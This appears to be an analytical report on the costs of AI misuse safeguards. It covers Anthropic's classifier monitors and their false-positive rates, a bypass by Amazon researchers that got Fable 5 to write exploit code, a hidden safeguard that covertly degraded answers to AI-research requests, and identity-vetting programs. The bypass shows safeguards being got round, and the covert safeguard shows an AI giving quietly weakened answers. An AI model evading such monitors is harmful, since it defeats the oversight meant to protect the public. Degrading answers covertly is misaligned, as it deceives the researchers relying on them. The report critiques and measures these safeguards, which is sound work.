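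In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tuned an early prototype classifier to withstand a contest in which outsiders tried to break it, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They then expanded the list of harmless subjects, adjusted the thresholds, and trained a version that covered only chemical weapons. With this version, the model refused over 95% of attempted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), compared with 14% without it. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. A similar classifier that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, so the wider scope placed a considerably larger burden on users.

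*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) made the system run on much less computation by screening traffic in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while writing its answer. For one open model, the researchers calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. The probe can therefore check all traffic. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier that reads the question and the answer together. The system then blocks the exchange only if a weighted average of the two scores is high enough.

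The researchers tried this on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of every 100,000 requests, the probe sent about 5,500 to the second stage, and the system flagged 50. A false alarm from the probe usually adds a little computing time instead of causing a refusal, so developers can make the probe very sensitive. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1%.

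The same summary misleadingly calls the change from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% drop, although the first figure is for additional refusals among conversations and the second is for flagged requests. In Cunningham and colleagues' side-by-side comparison, the older design has a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the newer rate is about a third lower. The summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were refused, and some of those refused were presumably real attacks.

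### The June launch

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names, Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted organizations and Fable 5 for everyone. Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Flagged requests fell back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

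Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it extended the block to most of biology and chemistry because it worried that well-funded attackers would use the model for dangerous research, and because the model had become much better at practical science. In one test, it predicted better than specialized models how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

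The block also caught schoolwork. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned outside test, the tester sent Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in a public set of multiple-choice exams:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
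| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One blocked question concerned natural selection among giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The test is too small to support the claim that the classifier was stricter about school biology than about virology, since a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten, but it does show that Fable 5 was close to useless for biology homework. The lack of blocked computer security questions is less reassuring than it looks, because exam questions about concepts are very different from the practical work that security teams do.

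Fallback made up for much of the loss on questions like these. Vals AI, the testing firm, gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.6% when each block counted as a failure. A student who accepted the weaker model's answers would have lost very little. Customers who connect their own software to the model have to set up fallback themselves, and without it they would have lost more than a third of the correct answers.

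In Anthropic's apps, a conversation that falls back to a weaker model stays there until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the original request is still part of the conversation. If the classifier fires on the third message of 50, the user may get weaker answers to that message and the 47 after it, but a count of fallbacks will show only one. The classifiers also check files, search results and saved memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. Famulare suspected a similar cause when Fable 5 blocked "hello!".

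The launch also brought a burden that refusal rates don't measure. Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to investigate attacks and false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations because that would have meant handing over its private questions.

### The hidden safeguard

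Anthropic disclosed its hidden safeguard on requests about AI development in one paragraph of Claude Fable 5's 319-page safety report, or system card. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company apologized after a day of protest and promised to make the safeguard visible.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Attackers can test a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so the developer needs time to make it robust. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic expected it to produce very few false positives. When Anthropic gave up secrecy, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

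However, nobody outside the company could check that expectation while the safeguard was hidden. Hidden false positives are also worse than visible ones, because a researcher who gets a refusal can try another model within a minute, but one who gets a subtly bad answer may spend days building on it.

Some critics objected to more than the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried. Making the safeguard visible does not address that complaint. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals, but the company has kept a narrow version that covers work such as designing AI chips and building systems to train large models.

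### Withdrawal and redeployment

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they lived. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

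The order did not cover Americans, but they lost the model for 19 days because the company could not apply it selectively. A user with fallbacks in 5% of sessions would need more than a year to lose as many sessions to the classifiers. The comparison is rough, but it shows how much burden such a rule can create.

To get the model back on the market, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The announcement gives no figure for this increase.

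By Anthropic's own account, programmers got little security in return for the blocked requests. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. A blocked attacker could have used one of those models instead. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the bypass, but if its tests are right, the new classifier mostly pushed a low-risk activity onto other models.

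Anthropic and several partners have since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks. The draft, which Anthropic published after the redeployment, gives the lowest rating to jailbreaks that offer an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide. If governments accepted such a scale, developers would have less reason to respond to every minor jailbreak by blocking another broad range of requests.

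### The safety margin

A classifier scores each request, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Lowering that threshold widens the safety margin. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 1,000 harmless requests and 90 harmful ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 20,000 harmless requests and 98 harmful ones. The wider margin therefore blocks 2,375 more harmless requests for each additional harmful request it stops. A developer should compare the harm prevented with this figure, because the average over all blocks, about 204 harmless requests for each harmful one, greatly understates the effect of widening the margin on legitimate users.

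The margin also limits what jailbreaks can reach. Many jailbreaks only slightly change what the classifier lets through. If the classifier blocks a wide band of harmless material next to the dangerous material, these jailbreaks reach only the harmless part. Anthropic puts Amazon's bypass in this category.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5 |
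|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, evading antivirus software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
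| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false positives |

Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in was benign use on this list, yet Fable 5 and Opus refused much of it. The categories describe what Anthropic wants the classifiers to do, and the classifiers don't always do it. Penetration testing is lawful and common, but Anthropic blocks it on purpose, so those refusals do not count as errors in its figures.

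### The August and September changes

On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. It had rewritten the biology constitution to describe the exempt, harmless subjects in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. Users could now ask about symptoms, lab results and coursework with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, though by then they went to the newer Opus 5.

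If Fable 5 still blocked all the dual-use questions after the update, this figure means that those questions caused at most 15% of the test's fallbacks at launch. At least 85% came from questions that Anthropic later decided to allow.

In September, though, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same improvement as an 85% drop in how often the classifier fires on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. That could be a much smaller change. Suppose the launch classifier had caused 1,000 fallbacks, 700 on elementary questions and 300 on professional research. Cutting all fallbacks by 85% would leave 150, while cutting only the elementary ones by 85% would leave 405, a fall of about 60%.

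Fable 5.1, released on September 1, had looser cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic announced that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session on average than under the previous safeguards. Axios, in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), reported only that some users could see a reduction of that size.

Elsewhere in the announcement, Anthropic claims 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure. Part of the improvement came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities. If, for example, 100 interventions fell to 40, and 30 of the 60 that disappeared were vulnerability searches, then interventions on everything else fell from 70 to 40, or 43%. Users benefit from both changes, but only the 43% drop would be evidence that the classifier had become more accurate.

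Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that its safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5, because the company chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model. Fable 5.1 also still blocks vulnerability searches in compiled programs, where the source code is not available, since attackers need such searches more often than defenders do.

Anthropic also published a rare direct measure of how much its safeguards reduce performance. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The stricter safeguards therefore kept the model from completing about one in 12 of the tasks it could otherwise do, even though Opus 4.8 took over when they intervened. The loss would be smaller for programmers whose work looks less like an attack than the test's tasks do.

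Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. The September percentages compare Fable 5.1 with Fable 5, so they do not apply to Fable 5.2.

### What the published rates count

Anthropic's main figures have almost nothing in common except the percent sign:

| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 0.38 points | Increase in refusals among 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
| January 2026 | 0.05% | Share of requests to Sonnet 4.5 that the classifiers flagged |
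| June 2026 | Under 5% | Share of Fable 5 sessions with at least one fallback |
| August 2026 | 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks, compared with the launch |
| September 2026 | 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session, compared with Fable 5 |

The apparent hundredfold difference between the January 2026 and June 2026 figures could come from counting requests in one and sessions in the other. A classifier that flagged 0.05% of requests at random would interrupt 4.9% of sessions of 100 requests each. Fable 5's classifiers were certainly broader than Sonnet 4.5's, since Anthropic says so, but we can't tell how much broader from these two figures.

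The session figure also includes blocks that Anthropic defines as correct. Malicious users are rare, so few of these blocks can have stopped one, but under that definition many could have involved professional biologists and penetration testers.

The number of blocks left after a percentage cut depends on how many there were before. A security engineer who had ten interventions per session would still have four after a 60% cut, while an ordinary programmer might go from one every 20 sessions to one every 50. In biology, if the launch classifier blocked 95% of questions, an 85% cut would still leave about one question in seven blocked. Anthropic could remove the uncertainty by publishing the block rates before and after each change.

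### Early release or delay

Anthropic argues that the alternative to the broad biology block was to hold Fable 5 back from everyone for weeks or months. Compared with that delay, the block harmed very few people. Biologists would have had to use an older model for biology in either case, but with the block they could use Fable 5 for other work. Programmers and lawyers got the new model sooner. The people harmed were mainly those who paid for help they didn't get, or whose conversations switched models halfway through.

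The argument is weaker if Anthropic had other options. It could have launched with a narrow biology classifier like those on its earlier models, but it rejected this because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a weapon maker substantial help not available elsewhere. Outsiders can't easily check that judgment. They also can't tell whether exemptions for schoolwork and medical questions could have come before August. Each exemption gives attackers another way to disguise a dangerous request, so testing the exemptions may have required two months.

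In August, Anthropic still advised professional biologists against using Fable 5 for research and drug development, and offered vetted access as the way around the block. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, had complained at the launch that the restrictions would hold back research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic agrees that AI could do the most good in biology and medicine. The field with the most to gain therefore bore much of the burden, and the case for early release does not justify leaving the burden on that field indefinitely.

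Monitoring could replace some blocking. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Fable 5 assess the safety of each conversation after it had answered. Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the user already has the answer, a mistaken flag doesn't interrupt their work, though it does reduce their privacy and take up a reviewer's time. Monitoring suits misuse that builds up over many conversations, such as a hacking campaign, but it is a poor substitute for blocking where one answer could be disastrous, because nobody can take the answer back. The false-positive rate was measured against another classifier, so it would not reflect any mistakes that the two systems share.

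### Other developers and outside audits

OpenAI has warned its users about similar problems without saying how often they occur. Kelly quotes OpenAI's September announcement of its Astra model in *Claude Fable 5.1*, a blog post for a company that sells controls for AI agents. OpenAI said that the safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity, and that it expected "more friction than we ultimately intend". When customers reach the model through their own software, a paused task stops. The warning helps customers plan, but they can't use it to compare OpenAI's safeguards with Anthropic's.

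In RefusalBench, an outside set of tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused far fewer harmless protein-design tasks than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The tests predate Fable 5 and cover one specialty, so they are weak evidence of how often each company's users are blocked today.

An independent auditor could produce comparable figures with the following from each developer:

- the number of requests, conversations, sessions and users, and how many of each had a block, by subject and product
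- the spread across users, including how many had blocks in most of their sessions
- a random sample of blocked requests, for reviewers to judge by the user's likely purpose as well as by the developer's rules
- a random sample of allowed requests, to estimate how much misuse gets through
- a record of what users did after a block, such as accepting the fallback, rewording the request or leaving
- a dated log of changes to the classifiers and their thresholds
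- permission to run the same test requests before and after each change

The auditor could estimate the share of blocked requests that were legitimate to within about five percentage points from a random sample of only 400, if reviewers could judge purpose reliably. Anthropic already holds 30 days of traffic for most Fable users, and it has used an AI model to grade samples of security requests in a way that protects privacy. Business traffic may become harder to access. Anthropic planned to introduce a system from the fall in which large customers store their own records and review flagged conversations themselves, so an auditor would have to ask each customer for permission.

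## Vetted access and identity checks for restricted models

Fable 5 is designed to block professional biologists and penetration testers, so a more accurate classifier would not unblock them. They can apply for vetted access. Applicants prove their identity, describe their work and usually let the developer keep records of their requests. In return, they get a stronger model, looser safeguards or both. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* calls this an "identity and trust-based framework". A security blog post, *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares such programs to the checks banks make on their customers.

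When a developer wrongly rejects a user's application for access, the user keeps running into the same blocks for months, which is a greater burden than losing one answer because a classifier wrongly blocked a request.

### What the programs ask and offer

Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Readies Rollout of New Cyber Model as Industry Shifts to Defense* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to a handpicked group of technology and security firms. The program is called Project Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned a much larger program, admitting thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now calls Daybreak.

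The two companies' programs have since become more alike. Each has a lower tier for defensive work and a higher one for red teams, who carry out penetration tests and other authorized attacks. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's help pages.

| | Anthropic: Defense Access | Anthropic: Red Team Access | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | OpenAI: Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
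| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations and individuals | Organizations |
| What they must show | Photo ID and possibly a selfie; business registration for organizations | The same, plus evidence of testing work and tighter security | Photo ID and a physical security key for individuals; a business identity check for organizations | A business identity check and separate approval |
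| Looser safeguards on the newest models | Yes, including Mythos 5.2 | Yes, including Mythos 5.2 | No, only on older models such as GPT-6 Sol | Yes, including GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None given | None given |

Anthropic also has a third tier, Specialized Access, for teams that test systems such as power grids and payment networks between banks. It reviews each applicant together with the US government and sets no target time for the review. Anthropic picked the Glasswing members in the spring and moved them into this tier without requiring new approval for current models, so they skipped the review that new applicants face.

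OpenAI is more cautious about its Astra models. During testing, Astra found two previously unknown software flaws and combined them in one attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). An individual can therefore get looser safeguards on Anthropic's newest Mythos model but not on OpenAI's newest models.

Biologists need a different program, because the Cyber Verification Program leaves Anthropic's biology safeguards in place. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. It was still invite-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic reported that it was setting up a life sciences program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. Outside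 the program, funded projects that trigger the biology classifiers may be exempted, according to Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants*.

A rejected applicant has few options. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days and recommends submitting stronger evidence. OpenAI lets them retry only if its verification system offers another attempt, and its support staff cannot overturn a rejection or explain the checks behind it. Neither company's published rules provide for an appeal to a separate reviewer.

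The companies' figures on admissions are just as limited. OpenAI's "thousands" was a planned number of admissions, and nobody can calculate an approval rate from it without knowing how many people applied.

### A large security firm

A large firm can meet most of the requirements with documents it already has. To apply for Red Team Access, a penetration testing company needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or credit for finding a recently catalogued software flaw. It must also attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its testers use. If the company qualifies for Defense Access, Anthropic gives it that access while it waits for a decision.

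A smaller firm without any of those proofs must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and produce a recent client reference or a redacted contract or report. Three experienced testers who started a company six months ago would fail the first condition, but they could apply by the other route if they had been credited with finding one new flaw.

The large firm's problems come after approval. Red Team Access covers up to 75 people, and every administrator in Anthropic's developer console counts toward the limit. If the firm exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. Approval also covers only the firm's own systems. Security firms make their money by testing other companies' systems, so they need a second approval, which takes about a week, for each service they sell. OpenAI's Daybreak doesn't allow work for customers and refers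 such firms to a separate partner program.

Data retention may be a larger obstacle than any of this, because the firm's contract with a client may forbid it from leaving the client's data with an outside company. An earlier application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organizations whose data Anthropic had agreed not to keep. Anthropic now admits them if they have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models.

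Admission can have commercial value beyond access to the model. The security company Mondoo advertises that Anthropic accepted it, which an equally competent rival still waiting for admission can't do. Vetting may therefore move some business from one legitimate firm to another.

### An independent researcher

An independent researcher can apply to Anthropic with a paid account, a photo ID and a description of the work. A two-day wait is reasonable for a planned project but could be too slow during an incident, since OpenAI's agents had access to Hugging Face's live systems for about that long. Independent researchers cannot get Red Team Access, which exploit development requires, however skilled they are.

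OpenAI also limits individuals to its lower tier. They must buy a physical security key and switch on a stricter login system that disables passwords and ordinary account recovery. Someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently. Members who don't comply go back to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. These rules burden honest users, but they also make it harder for a thief to take over a trusted account.

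Some applicants have had trouble with the checks themselves. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher said that Anthropic approved them instantly but OpenAI repeatedly rejected them, even though the outside company that checks IDs had accepted their documents. A coworker got through after trying several devices. An OpenAI representative replied that verification "does not support retries or appeals". In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a certified bug bounty hunter (someone companies pay for reporting flaws), described an ID check that kept failing and starting over.

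OpenAI has also admitted that it mistakenly removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts while correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologized and asked the users to reapply. One of them wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that the new check declared them ineligible after they had had access for more than a month. Another user's work email address was incompatible with the stricter login. According to *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, support suggested a personal account, which OpenAI's system also rejected. OpenAI allows each person to verify only one account or organization, which might explain the rejection.

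These posts show that the failures happen, but not how often, because people who pass a check in five minutes rarely write about it.

Access requirements can also deter developers from applying. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, November 2026), a senior product engineer wrote that Claude Code had found a simple flaw in the engineer's own product, but Anthropic's safeguards then interrupted the work. The engineer objected to waiting several business days, handing over a passport and giving up any data-retention exemption without a guarantee of approval. GLM 5.3, an open model on European servers, confirmed the flaw and helped fix it.

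This is one angry person's account, and it is partly overstated, since some organizations can keep their exemptions. Anthropic says ordinary secure development doesn't require vetting, so the block may have been a false positive. The engineer apparently never applied, so Anthropic's records would contain a few blocked requests and no rejected application, even though the program had failed to help someone it was meant for.

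### A scientist in a country the provider does not serve

A scientist in an unserved country may be unable to start the process, because OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region and accepts IDs only from countries and territories on its list. OpenAI also warns customers that they may have trouble logging in while traveling in an unsupported region. Moving abroad might not help, because OpenAI requires an ID issued by the person's own government. A virologist from an unserved country who works in Berlin could still fail the check.

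Verification can fail even with documents from a supported country. A solo developer in *Requesting Staff Assistance* submitted a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for a different OpenAI verification. The system flagged a mismatch with the developer's English-language account and blocked further attempts. Another user, ryanlldridge, had a similar problem after submitting a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical card.

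Anthropic considers where an organization operates, including the risk there that someone will divert the model's abilities or that a government will force the organization to share its access. These risks are real, and a careful laboratory can't remove them by improving its own conduct. An honest bank customer from a gray-listed country is in much the same position.

Governments can add further limits. DIGIT reported that after the June export controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a group of US organizations that the government had approved, while other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad kept waiting. A foreign partner could therefore pass Anthropic's vetting and still lose access to the model.

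If the scientist can use an open model instead, the burden is the difference in quality between the two models plus the cost of running the open one. The difference in quality could be small for summarizing papers and large for designing a protein.

### A pause on general release

The broadest way to deny access is to release a model only to a restricted group. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic had chosen general release for Fable 5 in June.

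Pausing a model's release affects programmers and lawyers as well as biologists, but it doesn't raise any refusal rate, because users can't send requests to a model they don't have. They can keep using existing models, so they lose only the improvement. If a new model would save a programmer two hours a week over the best one available, the programmer loses 16 hours in an eight-week pause. If a competitor releases an equally good model after three weeks, the loss falls to six hours plus the time spent switching.

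Anthropic could still give new models to vetted customers during such a pause. Approval would then be worth more, and wrongly rejecting a customer would do more harm.

### When nobody knows who was legitimate

In September 2026 Anthropic blocked a group of researchers after their behavior raised alarms, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. They were working scientists, and Anthropic acknowledged in its threat report that it could not be certain they meant harm, so some or all of the blocks may have been false positives.

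Identity and credential checks can establish who a person is and make them easier to trace, but they can't establish what that person intends to do. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs, and scientists in such a program would have real degrees and employers. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

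When investigators can't determine whether some blocked users meant harm, a developer can calculate only a range for the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless users who were blocked. For example, a developer might block 40 of the 10,000 biologists who use its model. Investigators might decide that five meant harm and 15 did not, and reach no conclusion about the other 20. If everyone who kept access was harmless, the false-positive rate is between 0.15% (15 ÷ 9,975) and 0.35% (35 ÷ 9,995). Between 38% and 88% of the blocks were mistakes (15 to 35 of the 40).

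Leaving out the 20 undecided cases would give a single figure of 75%. That figure assumes that the undecided cases resemble the decided ones, which is doubtful because investigators presumably settled the easy cases first. The range depends on the investigators having decided the other 20 cases correctly.

### Measures that do not require knowing intent

Developers can measure much of the burden of vetting without deciding which applicants were legitimate. The simplest measure is waiting time, as long as it includes applications that are still open. If a developer answers 70 of 100 applications in two days and the other 30 are still waiting after 30 days, the average wait is two days for the answered applications but at least 10.4 days for all 100. Anthropic should report waiting times separately for each tier, since its target for Defense Access is much shorter than its target for Red Team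 Access.

Approval rates should be broken down by the applicant's size and country. A developer that approves 880 of 900 companies and 20 of 100 individuals has an overall approval rate of 90%, but it rejects four out of five individuals. An auditor can use that gap to decide which rejections to read first, though it doesn't prove unfairness, because individuals may be riskier or send weaker evidence. Countries where nobody may apply have no approval rate, so the developer should list them as closed instead of leaving them out.

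Abandoned applications can affect the results even more. Suppose 1,000 people start an application, 400 stop when they learn that they need a hardware key or a passport, and the developer approves 540 of the remaining 600. The approval rate is 90%, but only 54% of those who started got access. Some of the 400 may have been attackers, whom the requirement is partly meant to deter. A short survey at the point where people leave could help identify why they stopped, though attackers would be unlikely to answer honestly.

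Reversals on appeal would show how often a second review changes the decision, but the companies would first have to offer appeals. Until then, Anthropic could count the rejected applicants it later approves on the same evidence. If the rules did not change in between, at least one of the two decisions was wrong.

OpenAI could learn something similar from the users it asked to verify again. It had already approved all of them, so it could publish how many failed the second check and why. The fault in its process may have let in some people who never qualified, and its requirements have since changed, so it would have to separate failures with those causes from failures caused by inconsistent checks.

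## The EU AI Act and small developers

Unlike vetting, which AI developers impose on their users, the EU's AI Act burdens the developers themselves, many of them small firms with harmless products. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its strictest duties don't start until December 2027, so the published costs are mostly forecasts. The two most quoted figures are up to €400,000 for a small firm and up to 17% of the cost of developing a system. Both come from a study finished in April 2021, three years before the EU passed the Act.

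### What a small firm has to do

A developer's duties under the Act depend mainly on what its AI system is for. A firm that sells spam filters has almost none, while one that makes customer-service chatbots mainly has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, grades students or keeps a medical device safe. A two-person firm selling such software has the same basic duties as a multinational.

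Most of these duties fall on the provider, the firm that sells the system under its own name. It has to manage risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, keep records, allow for human oversight, and test for accuracy and security. It also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. The system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the requirements, before it goes on sale. Providers of hiring or education software do this check themselves, while makers of some biometric systems and many regulated products need an outside auditor.

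Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have separate duties, mainly to document the model and inform the firms that build on it. Few small firms train such models, but many adapt them. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a firm that adapts a model counts as the provider of a new one only if the adaptation used more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. A small firm's adaptation normally uses far less.

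A small firm is more likely to take on duties by changing a system's purpose. If three people turn a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants, they become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the chatbot's original provider must then share its documentation, explain known limitations and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. It can add that statement to its terms at no cost, and the small firm then has all the duties but a weaker claim to the documents. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief, reports that developers of high-risk systems already have trouble getting compliance information, particularly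 about open-source models.

### The timetable in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them a few days beforehand. It entered into force on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready and the burden had turned out heavier than expected.

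| Duties | Start |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Marking AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 (December 2, 2026 for systems already on sale) |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

A high-risk system put on sale before the Act's requirements for it take effect generally doesn't have to comply until the provider significantly changes its design. A firm can therefore delay the cost of compliance by launching early and avoiding significant design changes, though its customers would miss the improvements.

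The Omnibus also reduced some of the paperwork. Small and medium-sized firms (fewer than 250 employees and limited revenue or assets) and "small mid-caps" (fewer than 750 employees) may use a simplified form for technical documentation, which outside auditors have to accept. Small and medium-sized firms may also simplify parts of their quality management, which only firms with fewer than ten employees could do before. This concession excludes firms with partner or linked companies, so a startup in which a larger company holds a big stake may not qualify. The Commission still has to write the form and the guidelines, so nobody knows how much money firms will save.

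Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that small mid-caps now get the limits on fines that smaller firms already had. For a breach of the high-risk duties, a small firm's limit is 3% of annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is lower. A firm with annual revenue of €500,000 could pay at most €15,000, much less than it would probably spend on compliance. Being unable to sell the product is a more serious threat, because authorities can order it off the market and business customers may refuse to buy a system without the required documentation.

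Some of the help for small developers is also late. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) defends the Act partly because of its regulatory sandboxes, where a firm can test a product under an authority's guidance and won't be fined if it follows the agreed plan. The Omnibus moved the deadline for countries to open these sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027. If a sandbox opens at the new deadline, a firm that waits for it would have four months before the duties for hiring software begin.

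### Where the 17% comes from

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of compliance in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the European Commission. They used a standard cost model, which multiplies the hours for each task by wages and the number of firms. They took the times from tables that the German government uses for this purpose and set the wage at €32 an hour.

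| Requirement | Hours | Labor cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86.3 | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37.2 | €1,190 |
| Information for users | 113.3 | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27.0 | €864 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79.2 | €2,533 |
| Total | 343.0 | €10,977 |

The estimated compliance cost included €500 for data, €5,000 for security testing and €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time. The total was €29,277, or 17.2% of the assumed €170,000 cost of developing a typical system.

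Renda and colleagues divided the value of the whole AI market by €170,000 and treated each portion as one "unit" of AI, rather than counting firms. A €340,000 system therefore counts as two units and costs twice as much to bring into compliance as a €170,000 one. By the same logic, a €17,000 system would need only 34 hours of work, which is hard to believe because its developer has to read the same law. Because the method makes compliance costs proportional to a system's value, the 17% figure can't show whether small developers bear more than their share.

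The percentage also depends on what the cost is compared with. Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Act*, re-ran the model for small firms and in one version used research and development spending instead of the market value of AI. A cost of €29,277 is 17% of €170,000 but 59% of €50,000.

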